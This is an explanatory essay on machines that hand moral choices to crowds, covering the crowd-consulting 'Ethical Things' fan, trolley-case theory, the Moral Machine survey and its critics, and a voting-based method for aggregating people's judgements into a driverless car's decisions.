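# Machines that put moral choices to a crowd: voting, moral agency and responsibility

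## What it means for a machine to put a moral choice to people

Some machines act without a person directing each step, and some of their actions help one person but leave another worse off. Machine ethics is the field of research that tries to make such machines behave morally. Some proposals in the field leave the hard choices to a crowd. The machine's software polls the crowd, or uses answers that a crowd gave earlier, and the machine acts on the result. The crowd may consist of paid workers, visitors to a website, the people whom the decision affects or a sample of the public. This approach is appealing because a designer who writes moral rules into a product imposes one firm's opinions on everybody who encounters it, and asking a crowd seems to avoid this.

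In this field, an autonomous machine is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include a driverless car and a fan that turns itself towards one person in a room and away from another.

### A fan that hires an adviser

Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini, two interaction designers, built such a fan for a project called "Ethical Things". Filip (2015) explains on the design site CreativeApplications.Net that when an ethical dilemma arises, the fan connects to a crowd-work site, where strangers do small online jobs for small fees. It posts a description of the situation, waits for a worker to reply with instructions, and follows them. The fan uses ordinary parts: an Arduino Yún (a hobbyist's circuit board that can go online) and some scripts in Python and PHP.

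The job takes a worker about a minute. In the example in Vice's *A Fat Man and a Skinny Man Are in a Room*, a fan shares a room with two people, one very fat and sweating a lot, the other thin and sweating less. The worker types a number to choose the fat person, the thin person, or a fair division between them, and writes one sentence explaining the choice.

The workers' replies varied. One in Bangladesh chose the fair division, reasoning that a fat man naturally sweats more but both men feel hot. Another, who was in Nepal according to InsideHook, gave the breeze to the thin guest because he did "not really like fat people" and thought they ought to sweat more. According to Vice, Rebaudengo and Cherubini did not disclose which answer most workers gave. The fan acts on a single reply, so the majority answer does not determine what it does.

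The owner has some influence over who replies, because dials and switches on the fan set the religion, education, sex and age that the software uses to choose a worker. The designers' text, which Nova quotes at length, gives as examples a middle-aged Muslim man with a doctorate and a young atheist woman. The designers wanted the adviser to share something of the owner's culture and beliefs. The fan follows the choice of one stranger who fits the profile, without holding a vote or combining opinions, although the site it draws on has a great many workers. Changing the education setting could therefore bring a different adviser and a different result for the same two guests. Burmon points out in *The Smart Devices of the Future Look Less Appealing* that somebody could just as well have a fan set to a worldview different from his own.

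Published accounts disagree about where the fan finds its workers and when it consults them. The project credits name rapidworkers and jobboy, and Burmon also names Rapid Workers, but the Vice article names Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The designers' text uses "mechanical turks" as a general term for the workers, which may be how Amazon's platform got into the press. The disagreement about timing matters more because it affects who makes the moral choices. According to the designers' text, the fan consults the crowd every time it faces a dilemma, so a person makes every moral choice. In InsideHook's version, the fan first runs its own algorithm and turns to the crowd only if that produces no decision, so rules that somebody wrote in advance settle the easy cases and determine which cases count as easy. The designers are the better authority on their own fan, but a real product would more likely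 use the second arrangement, since no household would pay a stranger each time a fan turned.

The fan is a piece of speculative design, built to make people think about a possible future rather than to be sold, and its low stakes are deliberate. In a passage that Protein quotes, the designers complain that debate about the ethics of machines focuses on life and death and neglects the mundane things around us. They ask whether a "smart" coffee machine that has information about its user's heart problems should serve him coffee when he asks for it. Cherubini also addressed graver cases in *Ethical Autonomous Vehicles*, a project about a near future in which most cars drive themselves.

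Rebaudengo and Cherubini claim that the fan's decision is "the fruit of real human moral reasoning". The adviser is human, if the site's workers are who they appear to be. It is harder to tell whether he reasons. He has to write a sentence, but the fan needs only his number, and nothing in the wording of the job makes the choice depend on the quality of the sentence. Low pay also gives him a reason to hurry. *Research Ethics in the Age of Digital Platforms* (2023) gives estimates of average earnings for such work that range from $2.10 to $3.30 an hour, counting the unpaid time workers spend looking for jobs. His reasons may not be moral ones either. The man in Nepal candidly gave his dislike of fat people as a reason, but most people would call that a prejudice. The design ensures only that some person gave some reason, which is much less than Rebaudengo and Cherubini claim.

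### The trolley case and the idea of a dilemma

Most writing about machines and moral dilemmas borrows from the trolley case. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track where five men are working and a track where one is. Anyone on the track he takes will die. She compared him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both would exchange one life for five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and the judge's plan appals them. Foot considered a traditional explanation, the doctrine of double effect, which says that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that he may not aim at. She had once found the arguments for it conclusive, but came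 to prefer the explanation that the duty not to injure people (a negative duty) is generally stronger than the duty to help them (a positive duty). The driver will injure somebody either way, so he has only negative duties to weigh and should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man in order to help others. Thomson, in *The Trolley Problem*, retold the story with a trolley whose brakes fail. In another variant, the footbridge case, the only way to stop the train is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people think it would be wrong to push him, as the New Statesman (2025) recounts, and philosophers still argue about why.

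All these stories trade one life for five, yet people judge them differently. A question to a crowd that lists only the casualties on each side therefore leaves out something that affects people's answers.

Designers of machines usually use "moral dilemma" to mean a choice in which every option has a serious moral cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines it more strictly, as a situation in which the agent ought to do each of two actions and can do each, but cannot do both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. This is not a genuine dilemma, because protecting people from harm plainly matters more than returning the weapon. Foot's driver does not face one either, if her answer is right. William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* has a harder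 case, in which a guard in a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses.

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would not allow genuine dilemmas, and a short argument supports this assumption. In the argument, OA means "the agent ought to do A".

1. In a dilemma, OA and OB both hold, and the agent cannot do both A and B.
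2. Someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, so O(A and B) holds.
3. "Ought" implies "can", so the agent can do both A and B, which contradicts the first line.

At least one of the argument's assumptions must be false. Bernard Williams accepted that moral dilemmas exist but rejected agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. E. J. Lemmon rejected "ought implies can". Opponents of dilemmas keep both principles and deny that the agent had two separate duties. They hold that Sophie had one duty, to save one child or the other, and would have met it by saving either.

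What a crowd could contribute depends on which view of moral dilemmas is right. If one duty overrides the other, there is a correct answer, which people may find or miss. If the duty is only to save one or the other, tossing a coin would work as well as a poll, except perhaps to the people who have to live with the outcome. If genuine dilemmas exist, whoever acts in one does something wrong, whatever the crowd has picked. The fan's problem hardly counts as a dilemma even in the loose sense, because the person who loses is only left warm and the options include sharing the breeze.

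### Agents, and three kinds of responsibility

Foot's solution is about duties, and not everything has duties. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and, on most accounts, can be held responsible for what it does. Normal adults are moral agents, but very young children and animals generally are not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, because they lack the necessary powers and capacities, though philosophers disagree about what those are. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) points out that moral philosophy developed on the often unspoken assumption that the agent is human, so nobody can be sure how far its theories apply to anything else.

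Replacing Foot's driver with software raises the question of who has the driver's duties. If the software is a moral agent, it faces the driver's conflict of duties and Foot's answer applies to it. Otherwise, nobody aboard the tram has any duties, and they fall on the people who built the system or put it into service. Those people may have done their work years earlier and known nothing of the six men on the tracks. Whether any machine could be a moral agent is a long-running dispute.

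"Responsibility" also has several meanings. We can set aside the everyday sense of a duty, as in a lawyer's responsibility to a client, but three others matter for machines that take advice.

- A person or thing is causally responsible for what it brings about. A small child can be responsible in this way, and so can a falling branch.
- A person is answerable for an act when others may properly ask for the reasons behind it and expect a reply.
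- A person is blameworthy when the act was wrong and blame is a fitting response to it. Many philosophers take this to include liability to some sanction.

A person can cause something without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that somebody who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but if he had no reason to expect one, it is doubtful that he is to blame. Theorists also disagree about which kinds of responsibility there are. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker argues that a complete theory has to explain all three notions, and that a prominent rival theory conflates attributability with answerability and neglects accountability. Critics reply that answerability is the only real kind of responsibility, and that what he calls accountability is the form answerability takes when somebody has broken an obligation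 to another person.

Suppose a guest sits sweating because the fan has turned away from her. The fan's motor, the worker's number, the owner's dials and the designers' code all helped cause this. The worker gave a reason, but she cannot question him about it. The owner is in the room, but can answer only for buying the fan and setting the dials. Burmon jokes that the owner of such a fan will have nobody else to blame. That seems hasty, because an owner who asked for an adviser of a certain age and religion had no more reason to expect contempt for fat people than the man at the switch had to expect an explosion, though the owner would have less of an excuse if it happened again.

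### Writing rules, learning from examples, asking

The oldest alternative to asking a crowd is for the designer to write down rules for the machine. People can check written rules, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* requires that a machine's ethical behavior be verifiable. But the designer must first choose a moral theory, which the same paper calls no simple question, and the rules can conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas, ranking the rules so that the higher always wins fails for two reasons. First, few pairs of moral rules have a fixed order. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but a grave promise can outweigh a trivial harm. Second, a ranking cannot help when one rule conflicts with itself, as "save your child" does in *Sophie's Choice*, where a mother can save only one of her two children.

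A designer can instead collect examples and train a model on them. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) did this with Delphi, a system of neural networks that learned from descriptive ethical judgements, meaning judgements about what people actually consider right or wrong. "Helping a friend" is generally good, but "helping a friend spread fake news" is not. They report that Delphi generalised well to new situations, while off-the-shelf language models of the time judged poorly and showed unjust biases. That comparison can't be applied to current models. When a model like Delphi judges a new case, it extends a pattern from other cases. No person has considered the new case, so the designer has to trust that the pattern holds there.

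Asking people avoids that gamble if they answer the same question the machine faces. A designer can ask experts or a crowd. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts two tools for exploring dilemmas. GenEth, by Anderson and Anderson, relies on expert review and compares pairs of actions by their ethical impact. The Moral Machine is a website that puts dilemmas about driverless cars to anyone who visits. Experts may reason more carefully, but a designer who prefers them has to decide who counts as an expert in right and wrong. Asking a crowd was attractive because it seemed to spare the designer such decisions.

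A machine that puts a moral choice to people still needs someone to write the question. Rebaudengo and Cherubini drew up the three options in the fan's job, and a worker who thought that the guests should open a window had no number to type for that answer. The three methods also mix in practice. A training set of moral judgements records what people think, and a machine that consults a crowd follows written rules about when to consult it and what to do with the reply.

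### Four questions that sort the designs

Designs that do ask a crowd differ in four ways that bear on whether the result has any authority: whom the designer asks, whether those people answer before the dilemma arises or during it, whether they judge particular cases or general principles, and whether the machine acts on one answer or on a combination of many. Combining many people's judgements into one decision is called aggregation.

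The fan is at one end of the range. *Crowdsourcing moral machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes the Moral Machine as a platform for building a picture of human opinion on how machines should handle moral dilemmas. The platform is a survey and does not control a car. Members of the Moral Machine team and other researchers also used answers from 1.3 million people on the site to build a voting algorithm, so that a machine could in principle act on those answers. The table adds a public panel that agrees on rules for a machine, because none of the other three involves asking people about principles.

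| Design | Who answers | When | About what | What the machine acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Things fan | One paid worker who fits the owner's settings | During the dilemma | The case at hand | One answer |
| Moral Machine survey | Visitors to a website | Before | Imagined cases | Nothing directly; the survey collects many answers |
| Voting algorithm | People who judged driverless-car cases | Before | Imagined cases, which a model extends to new ones | A combination of many answers |
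| Public panel | A sample of the public | Before | Principles | Rules that the panel agrees on |

The answers to the four questions depend on one another. Protein remarks that the fan's method is unlikely to suit devices that need an immediate decision. A car about to crash is the extreme case, because no worker can read a description and type a number in the time it takes to brake. The car's designer therefore has to ask the crowd beforehand, when nobody knows which dilemma will occur. The crowd must then either judge imagined cases, in the hope that the real one will resemble them, or agree on principles, which brings back the conflicts between rules that made written rules unsatisfactory.

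Asking many workers instead of one also involves a tradeoff. A fan that combined a thousand replies would reduce the influence of the man who dislikes fat people, unless many of the others agreed with him. But it would lose the explanation that a single worker sends with his number. Many of the thousand explanations would be incompatible, and the fan would have no single reason for the combined result to show the guest.

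## What the crowd is asked: the Moral Machine survey

The largest attempt to ask a crowd in advance is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened in June 2016. By December 2017 it had collected 39.6 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used these decisions in *The Moral Machine experiment* to describe what people think a driverless car should do when it cannot save everyone.

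### What a visitor sees

Visitors to the site see a driverless car whose brakes have suddenly failed. Two pictures show the possible outcomes. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other, it swerves and kills a different group. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture. This kind of choice between two outcomes is called a pairwise comparison. In the example Awad and colleagues print, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

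Each group has one to five characters, which the software picks from 20 types, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The drawings are small, so respondents can press a button to read a written description.

Each session has 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas on each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit people against overweight people, and high social status against low. In all 12, the software also randomly chooses which group the car will hit if it does nothing, whether both groups are on foot or one is riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These settings allow about 26 million different dilemmas. After the last dilemma, the site shows visitors which character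 they spared most and how their priorities compare with everyone else's, and lets them share the result with friends.

The survey has no option for the car to drive more slowly or stop safely. The designers left those options out because they wanted people to face a hard choice.

### From clicks to preferences

A single click reveals little about a visitor's reasons. Somebody who saves three children and lets one old man die may care about the number of lives, the ages, or the fact that the old man was jaywalking. To separate these reasons, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that depends on the software having varied the features at random. For age, the quantity they estimated is

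effect of age = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

where each probability is an average over all the combinations of the other features. Jaywalkers, passengers and so on are about equally common among the young and the old groups, so their influence cancels out.

In dilemmas that set young against old, the probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older group. The car spares exactly one group, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors saved the younger group about three times in four. Only the preferences for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. Among individual characters, they most favoured sparing the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they ranked the criminal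 below the dog.

Nearly half a million visitors also filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to their answers to the dilemmas, and no group that Awad and colleagues examined reversed any of the nine preferences. Men, for example, preferred to spare women, though less strongly than women did.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues scored each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents on nine preferences, then used an algorithm to group countries with similar scores. Three clusters emerged. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in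 the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, where people also cared more about sparing women and fit people and less about putting humans before pets. The clusters mostly share the same preferences but hold them with different strength.

Some of the variation correlates with characteristics of the countries. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more. The farther a country was from the United States on a standard measure of culture, the more its answers differed from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the answers reflect real attitudes and not careless clicking. That seems fair, since careless clicks would not correlate with a country's rule of law or inequality.

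### A description or an instruction

Awad and colleagues offer the results as information for policymakers, who in their view need not follow public opinion but should know when they are about to go against it. Their example is the code for automated driving that a German ethics commission issued in 2017. The code puts human life above animal life, as most visitors did. It also forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that adopts this rule will have to explain itself when a driverless car kills a child, but they do not conclude that the commission was wrong.

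They are less cautious at the end of their paper, where they look forward to machines that will "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has settled on them. Before the paper came out, members of the team had helped build the voting algorithm that turns the site's data into decisions.

The two uses require different standards. A survey that finds people favour executives over homeless people has succeeded as a survey, and may help to expose a prejudice, but a car that acted on the finding would run homeless people over because they were homeless. Weaknesses in the data also matter more once a machine acts on the data, whether or not a majority has the moral authority to decide such things.

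### Who took part

The respondents were people who had heard of the site and chose to visit it, rather than an invited sample of the public. Among those who gave their details, only 27 percent were women, and most visitors were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so some national scores are based on very few people.

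Awad and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that, with so many features to test, it would have been nearly impossible to get representative samples in hundreds of countries. To check how much the imbalance mattered, they also reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education. All the effects kept their direction and order except the one comparing passengers with pedestrians, which was already among the weakest.

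This check eases the concern about young men as a group, but it cannot correct for whatever leads some young men to take the survey and others not to. Awad and colleagues add that their visitors probably resemble the people who will use driverless cars first. That may be useful to a carmaker, but pedestrians will encounter these cars whether or not they are interested in the technology.

### What a forced choice leaves out

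A more damaging objection is that visitors had to choose between two pictures, so those who thought a car should ignore age or sex could not say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations, and split them at random into two halves. One half chose, feature by feature, whether cars should kill group A to save group B or the reverse. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

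The half of the participants who were not offered equal treatment as a third option gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors, so the different sample does not explain the other half's answers. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but when equal treatment was offered, 97.9 percent chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every feature except the number of lives.

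The Moral Machine researchers replied to Bigman and Gray that the third option was attractive partly because it left out the word "kill". They argued that it could just as accurately be worded as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, as the researchers point out. Yet 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore sex, and 84.7 percent wanted it to ignore status. Wording clearly affects the answers, but it can't account for majorities of that size.

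The reply also argues that visitors could have expressed a wish for equality through their clicks. Someone who thinks age should not count can ignore it when choosing, and if millions of people had done so, the effect of age would have vanished. But it would have vanished only if nearly everyone had ignored age. Suppose that 49 percent of visitors always saved the younger group and the other 51 percent paid no attention to age. The second group would save the young half the time, an effect of zero, so the average would be 0.49, the published figure. Nothing suggests that visitors divided so neatly, but the average alone cannot show whether a majority wanted the car to ignore age.

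The Moral Machine team had better evidence in previously unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each preference. They could move a slider towards one side, such as the young or the old, or leave it in the middle to count both equally. More than 585,000 people moved at least one slider. The table compares their settings with the other results.

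| Preference | Choices between two pictures | Bigman and Gray, with an equality option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Strong | Still more popular than equality | Strong |
| Young over old | Strong | About 80 percent chose equality | Strong |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | Moderate | Equality led in the first study; 53.1 percent spared the lawful in the second | Strong |
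| High status over low | Clear | Equality led | Equality most common |
| Women over men | Clear but weaker | 97.9 percent chose equality | Equality most common |

Each slider started at a position that the software had estimated from the visitor's earlier clicks, which may have kept people close to their first answers. The authors therefore also looked only at people who had moved the slider in question, and the results barely changed. They concede the point on status, where visitors' clicks favoured the rich but the same visitors wanted equality when asked outright. They suspect that the clicks reflected a bias the visitors would not endorse. The disagreement about age remains, and people's answers there do seem to depend on how the question is asked.

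A car that treats people equally still needs a way to choose whom to hit. Bigman and Gray's third study gives some idea of what people want it to consider. Of 993 Americans, 89.9 percent preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people on each side and whether the car would have to swerve, over one that also considers age, sex and status.

Other researchers have begun to offer more than three options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants judged moral dilemmas, one with the usual two options and one that added a compromise and a way of reframing the problem. Only 31 people took part, so the study is more interesting here for its design than for what it could show about public opinion.

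### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

A visitor to the Moral Machine judges the crash as a bystander. In the month the site opened, three members of its team, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), published *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which suggests that this viewpoint matters. In six online studies, participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, and hoped that other people would buy them. But they preferred to have a car that always protects its passengers themselves, and they disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers. The three researchers feared that such a law could lead to more deaths, because people might put off buying driverless cars and keep driving more dangerous ones.

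Awad and colleagues did not vary whether the people at risk were the visitor's own relatives. They defend the omission by noting that their earlier work found no strong effect of such ties on moral judgement. A person can believe that the car should save the larger group even with his own family inside, and still decline to buy it. The Moral Machine records only the belief, so a carmaker who used it to forecast sales would overestimate them.

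People disagree about which of the two should guide a machine. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* quotes with approval the view that a machine's ethical decisions should rest on decisions people make in the same context, which favours putting them in a simulated driving seat. The survey's designers would rather a car did what people think best when sitting comfortably at home, because a driver with half a second to react acts on reflex, whereas engineers can program a car ahead of time. Their argument is persuasive about reflexes but less so about the wish to protect one's own passengers, which people also express when they are sitting at home.

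### Asking the same person again

If people's answers change from week to week, a designer who asks only once may be recording a passing mood. The Moral Machine cannot show how often answers change, because it has 26 million possible dilemmas and a visitor rarely sees the same one twice. The best evidence comes from a different life-and-death choice, between two patients who need the only available kidney.

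Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with their details reordered to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 participants, people almost never changed their minds about easy cases. In each of the three cases that divided the participants, they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 were consistent throughout.

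People do not seem to have changed their answers out of haste. In the divisive cases they took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. They changed their answers more often when their other answers suggested that they saw the two patients' claims as nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, surprisingly close to the 73 percent or so for models of two different people. The fitting explains part of the disagreement between models of the same person, since models of an imaginary person who followed fixed rules agreed only 89 percent of the time.

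A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to the same question 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the question was hard. Some seemed to settle on a simpler rule as the sessions went on, while others just wavered. A designer would want to respect a change of mind that came from reflection and ignore one that came from tiredness, but could not tell which was which from the choices alone.

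Neither study was about cars, and the participants had nothing at stake. But people may also change their answers in trolley cases. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

The effect of this inconsistency depends on the machine's design. A machine that acts on one person's reply, as the Ethical Things fan does, might have received a different reply from the same worker on another day. In a large crowd, most of the inconsistency cancels out. If 70 percent of people favour saving group A and everyone contradicts their own view one time in ten, the count comes to 66 percent, still a majority for group A. Consistent with this, the preferences kept their direction and order when Awad and colleagues reanalysed only each visitor's first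 complete session. The changes don't cancel out when something sways everybody at once, such as news that a driverless car has killed a child, and a large crowd helps little when opinion is almost evenly divided. It also doesn't help the person who loses. Boerstler and colleagues remark that patients care which of them is chosen, even if the person choosing is indifferent.

### Later tests and more realistic traffic

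In a small 2025 laboratory study, *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, participants saw the website's original pictures and were told to answer on gut instinct. They again favoured humans, larger groups and pedestrians. The preference for staying on course, which was weak in the original data, did not reach statistical significance. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave the dilemmas to 52 language models instead of people.

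Driving simulators have produced similar results. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer et al., 2026) summarises experiments in which people steer through a virtual street and cannot avoid hitting something. Most participants spare humans before animals, groups before individuals and the young before the old, although pavements and crossings can make them less willing to sacrifice someone. One experiment found no significant difference between people who read about a crash, those who watched it on a screen and those who saw it through a headset. The preferences for humans and for more lives have therefore held across different samples and media, as has the preference for the young when equality is not an explicit option.

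The simulators keep the least realistic part of the website, the certainty that somebody will die. In the Moral Machine the car also knows for certain who is a child and who is a doctor. Awad and colleagues admit that no real car could know this, and say they simplified to keep the project manageable. The designers have since argued that rare crashes still matter because the same trade-offs arise in ordinary driving as small shifts of risk. For example, a car that moves away from a lorry gets closer to the cyclist on its other side. Suppose that conventional cars kill 100 people, and that two programs for driverless cars would each cut this to 20. One would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, the other 1 passenger and 19 cyclists, and someone has to choose between them. The designers accept that answers about certain deaths are only a starting point for this choice.

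Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked about such shifts directly in a representative survey in Germany. Respondents used an interactive picture of ordinary traffic to show how a driverless car should behave. They were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users, and did not simply minimise the chance of a collision. They were more generous than the buyers whom Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan described, perhaps because a slightly higher risk is easier to accept than certain death and because they did not have to pay for the car.

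Cecchini and colleagues showed people everyday traffic scenes in which nobody died. They varied the driver's character, whether he obeyed the rules, and whether a collision followed. A driver might be rushing an injured passenger to hospital, or he might be drunk. The first study used 457 professional ethicists, and the second used lay people. In both, the driver's character strongly and consistently influenced participants' judgments, while rule-following and collisions had less reliable effects. The Moral Machine varies who gets hurt and whether the pedestrians obey the law, but visitors don't learn why the car is on the road or how it was driving before its brakes failed.

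## Turning answers into a decision

The Moral Machine website collected millions of judgments, but a car will almost never meet a dilemma that somebody judged there, and the people who judged similar ones disagreed. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) presents a procedure that deals with both problems, built from the website's data. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for turning individual preferences into collective decisions. Since philosophers have not agreed on ethical principles that a programmer could write down, the paper proposes that the machine act on an aggregate of people's opinions instead. This is a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

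### Four steps

1. Collect comparisons. People choose between pairs of outcomes, ideally a few dozen pairs each.
2. Learn each voter's weights. From these choices, software estimates a weight vector for each person, a list of numbers saying how much each feature of an outcome counts for him.
3. Average the weights. The mean of all the weight vectors becomes the summary model, a single set of weights that stands in for all the voters.
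4. Choose. When a dilemma arises, the machine scores each available outcome with the summary weights and carries out the one with the highest score.

Only the choice between outcomes happens in the car. In the Moral Machine version, each outcome has 23 features: whether the characters at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 types, and how many there are in total.

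To learn the weights, the software needs an assumption about how weights lead to answers. Write β for a voter's weight vector, and x and z for the features of two outcomes. The score of x is β · x, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Noothigattu and colleagues assume that

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two outcomes have equal scores, the voter is equally likely to choose either. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring outcome a probability of 0.84, and a lead of 2 gives it about 0.98. The idea, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, is that a person's impression of an outcome is its score plus a random error, and that he picks whichever outcome seems better at that moment.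 The model therefore allows for some of the wavering that the kidney studies found.

The software then searches for the weights that make the voter's answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The search can't get stuck on weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall, so it is fast enough to repeat for more than a million people.

The voters' models are averaged into one because a car has only a fraction of a second to decide. Ideally, this summary model would reproduce the mix of rankings that all the voters' models give combined. Noothigattu and colleagues saw no straightforward way to find the weights that do this best. They instead chose weights whose scores come as close as possible to the voters' average scores, and proved that the plain mean of the voters' weights achieves this. The two aims usually lead to the same choice, but not always.

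### Three voters and one crash

Suppose outcomes have only two features, the number of people saved and the number of passengers among them. A car can swerve and save two pedestrians, so x = (2, 0), or stay on course and save its one passenger, so z = (1, 1). Of the three voters, Ana counts everybody equally, Ben gives passengers more weight than pedestrians, and Carl gives them less.

| | Weights | Score of x | Score of z | Probability of choosing x |
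|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Ben | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| Carl | (0.6, −0.4) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Summary model | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

The summary model saves the two pedestrians, by 1.4 to 0.9. Two of the three voters would also save them, and averaging the three voters' probabilities gives the same result, at 0.66.

If Ben instead cares far more about passengers, with weights of (0.5, 4), the mean becomes (0.7, 1.2) and the passenger wins by 1.9 to 1.4. Ana and Carl have not changed their minds, so two of the three voters still prefer to save the pedestrians, and the average probability of choosing x is still about 0.56. Averaging the weights puts no limit on Ben's influence, but in a vote he can at most give his whole vote to the passenger, which he was already fairly likely to do.

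Ben gets his way because his answers are highly predictable. The model assumes random error of the same size for everyone, so more predictable answers produce larger weights. Some people would think it fair for Ben to prevail if he felt more strongly, but the model cannot measure strength of feeling. A man who always saves the passengers, whatever the numbers, gets larger weights than a woman who cares just as much but wavers on the hard cases. Averaging therefore gives him more influence, and Noothigattu and colleagues offer no argument that he deserves it.

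The same feature of the model causes trouble when a person gives few answers. If some set of weights fits all of that person's answers, doubling the weights makes the answers even more probable under the model, so maximum likelihood alone does not determine their size. This must happen often when there are more weights than answers. The published description mentions only plain maximum likelihood, so the size of many voters' weights, and with it their influence, may depend on where the software stopped searching.

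### Why the choice of voting rule seems not to matter

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, so a designer has to choose a rule before a vote can determine what the machine does. Suppose 100 people rank three manoeuvres. Forty rank braking first, then swerving left, then swerving right. Thirty-five rank swerving right first, then swerving left, then braking. The other twenty-five rank swerving left first, then swerving right, then braking. Plurality, which counts only first places, selects braking. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so swerving left wins with 125 points, against 95 for swerving right and 80 for braking.

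Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this difficulty does not arise within their summary model. The outcome with the highest score always wins or ties for the win under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never turns a winner into a loser because some voters moved it up their rankings. Plurality, the Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions.

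The proof sorts all possible rankings into pairs. If option a has a higher score than option b, each ranking that places a above b is paired with the one that swaps them and leaves everything else alone. Because the random errors follow the same bell curve for every option, the ranking that favours a is at least as probable as its partner, and so has at least as much support. A rule that selected b and left out a would have to favour b for its label or penalise a for its popularity, and the three conditions rule out both.

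Noothigattu and colleagues also show that under the Borda count and some other rules, the summary model's choice is stable, meaning that the winner stays the same if a losing option drops out. This can fail with real ballots. In their example, the Borda count selects one option from five, but a different one when two of the losers are removed. Without stability, a car whose options change as it skids could switch its choice just because a losing option dropped out.

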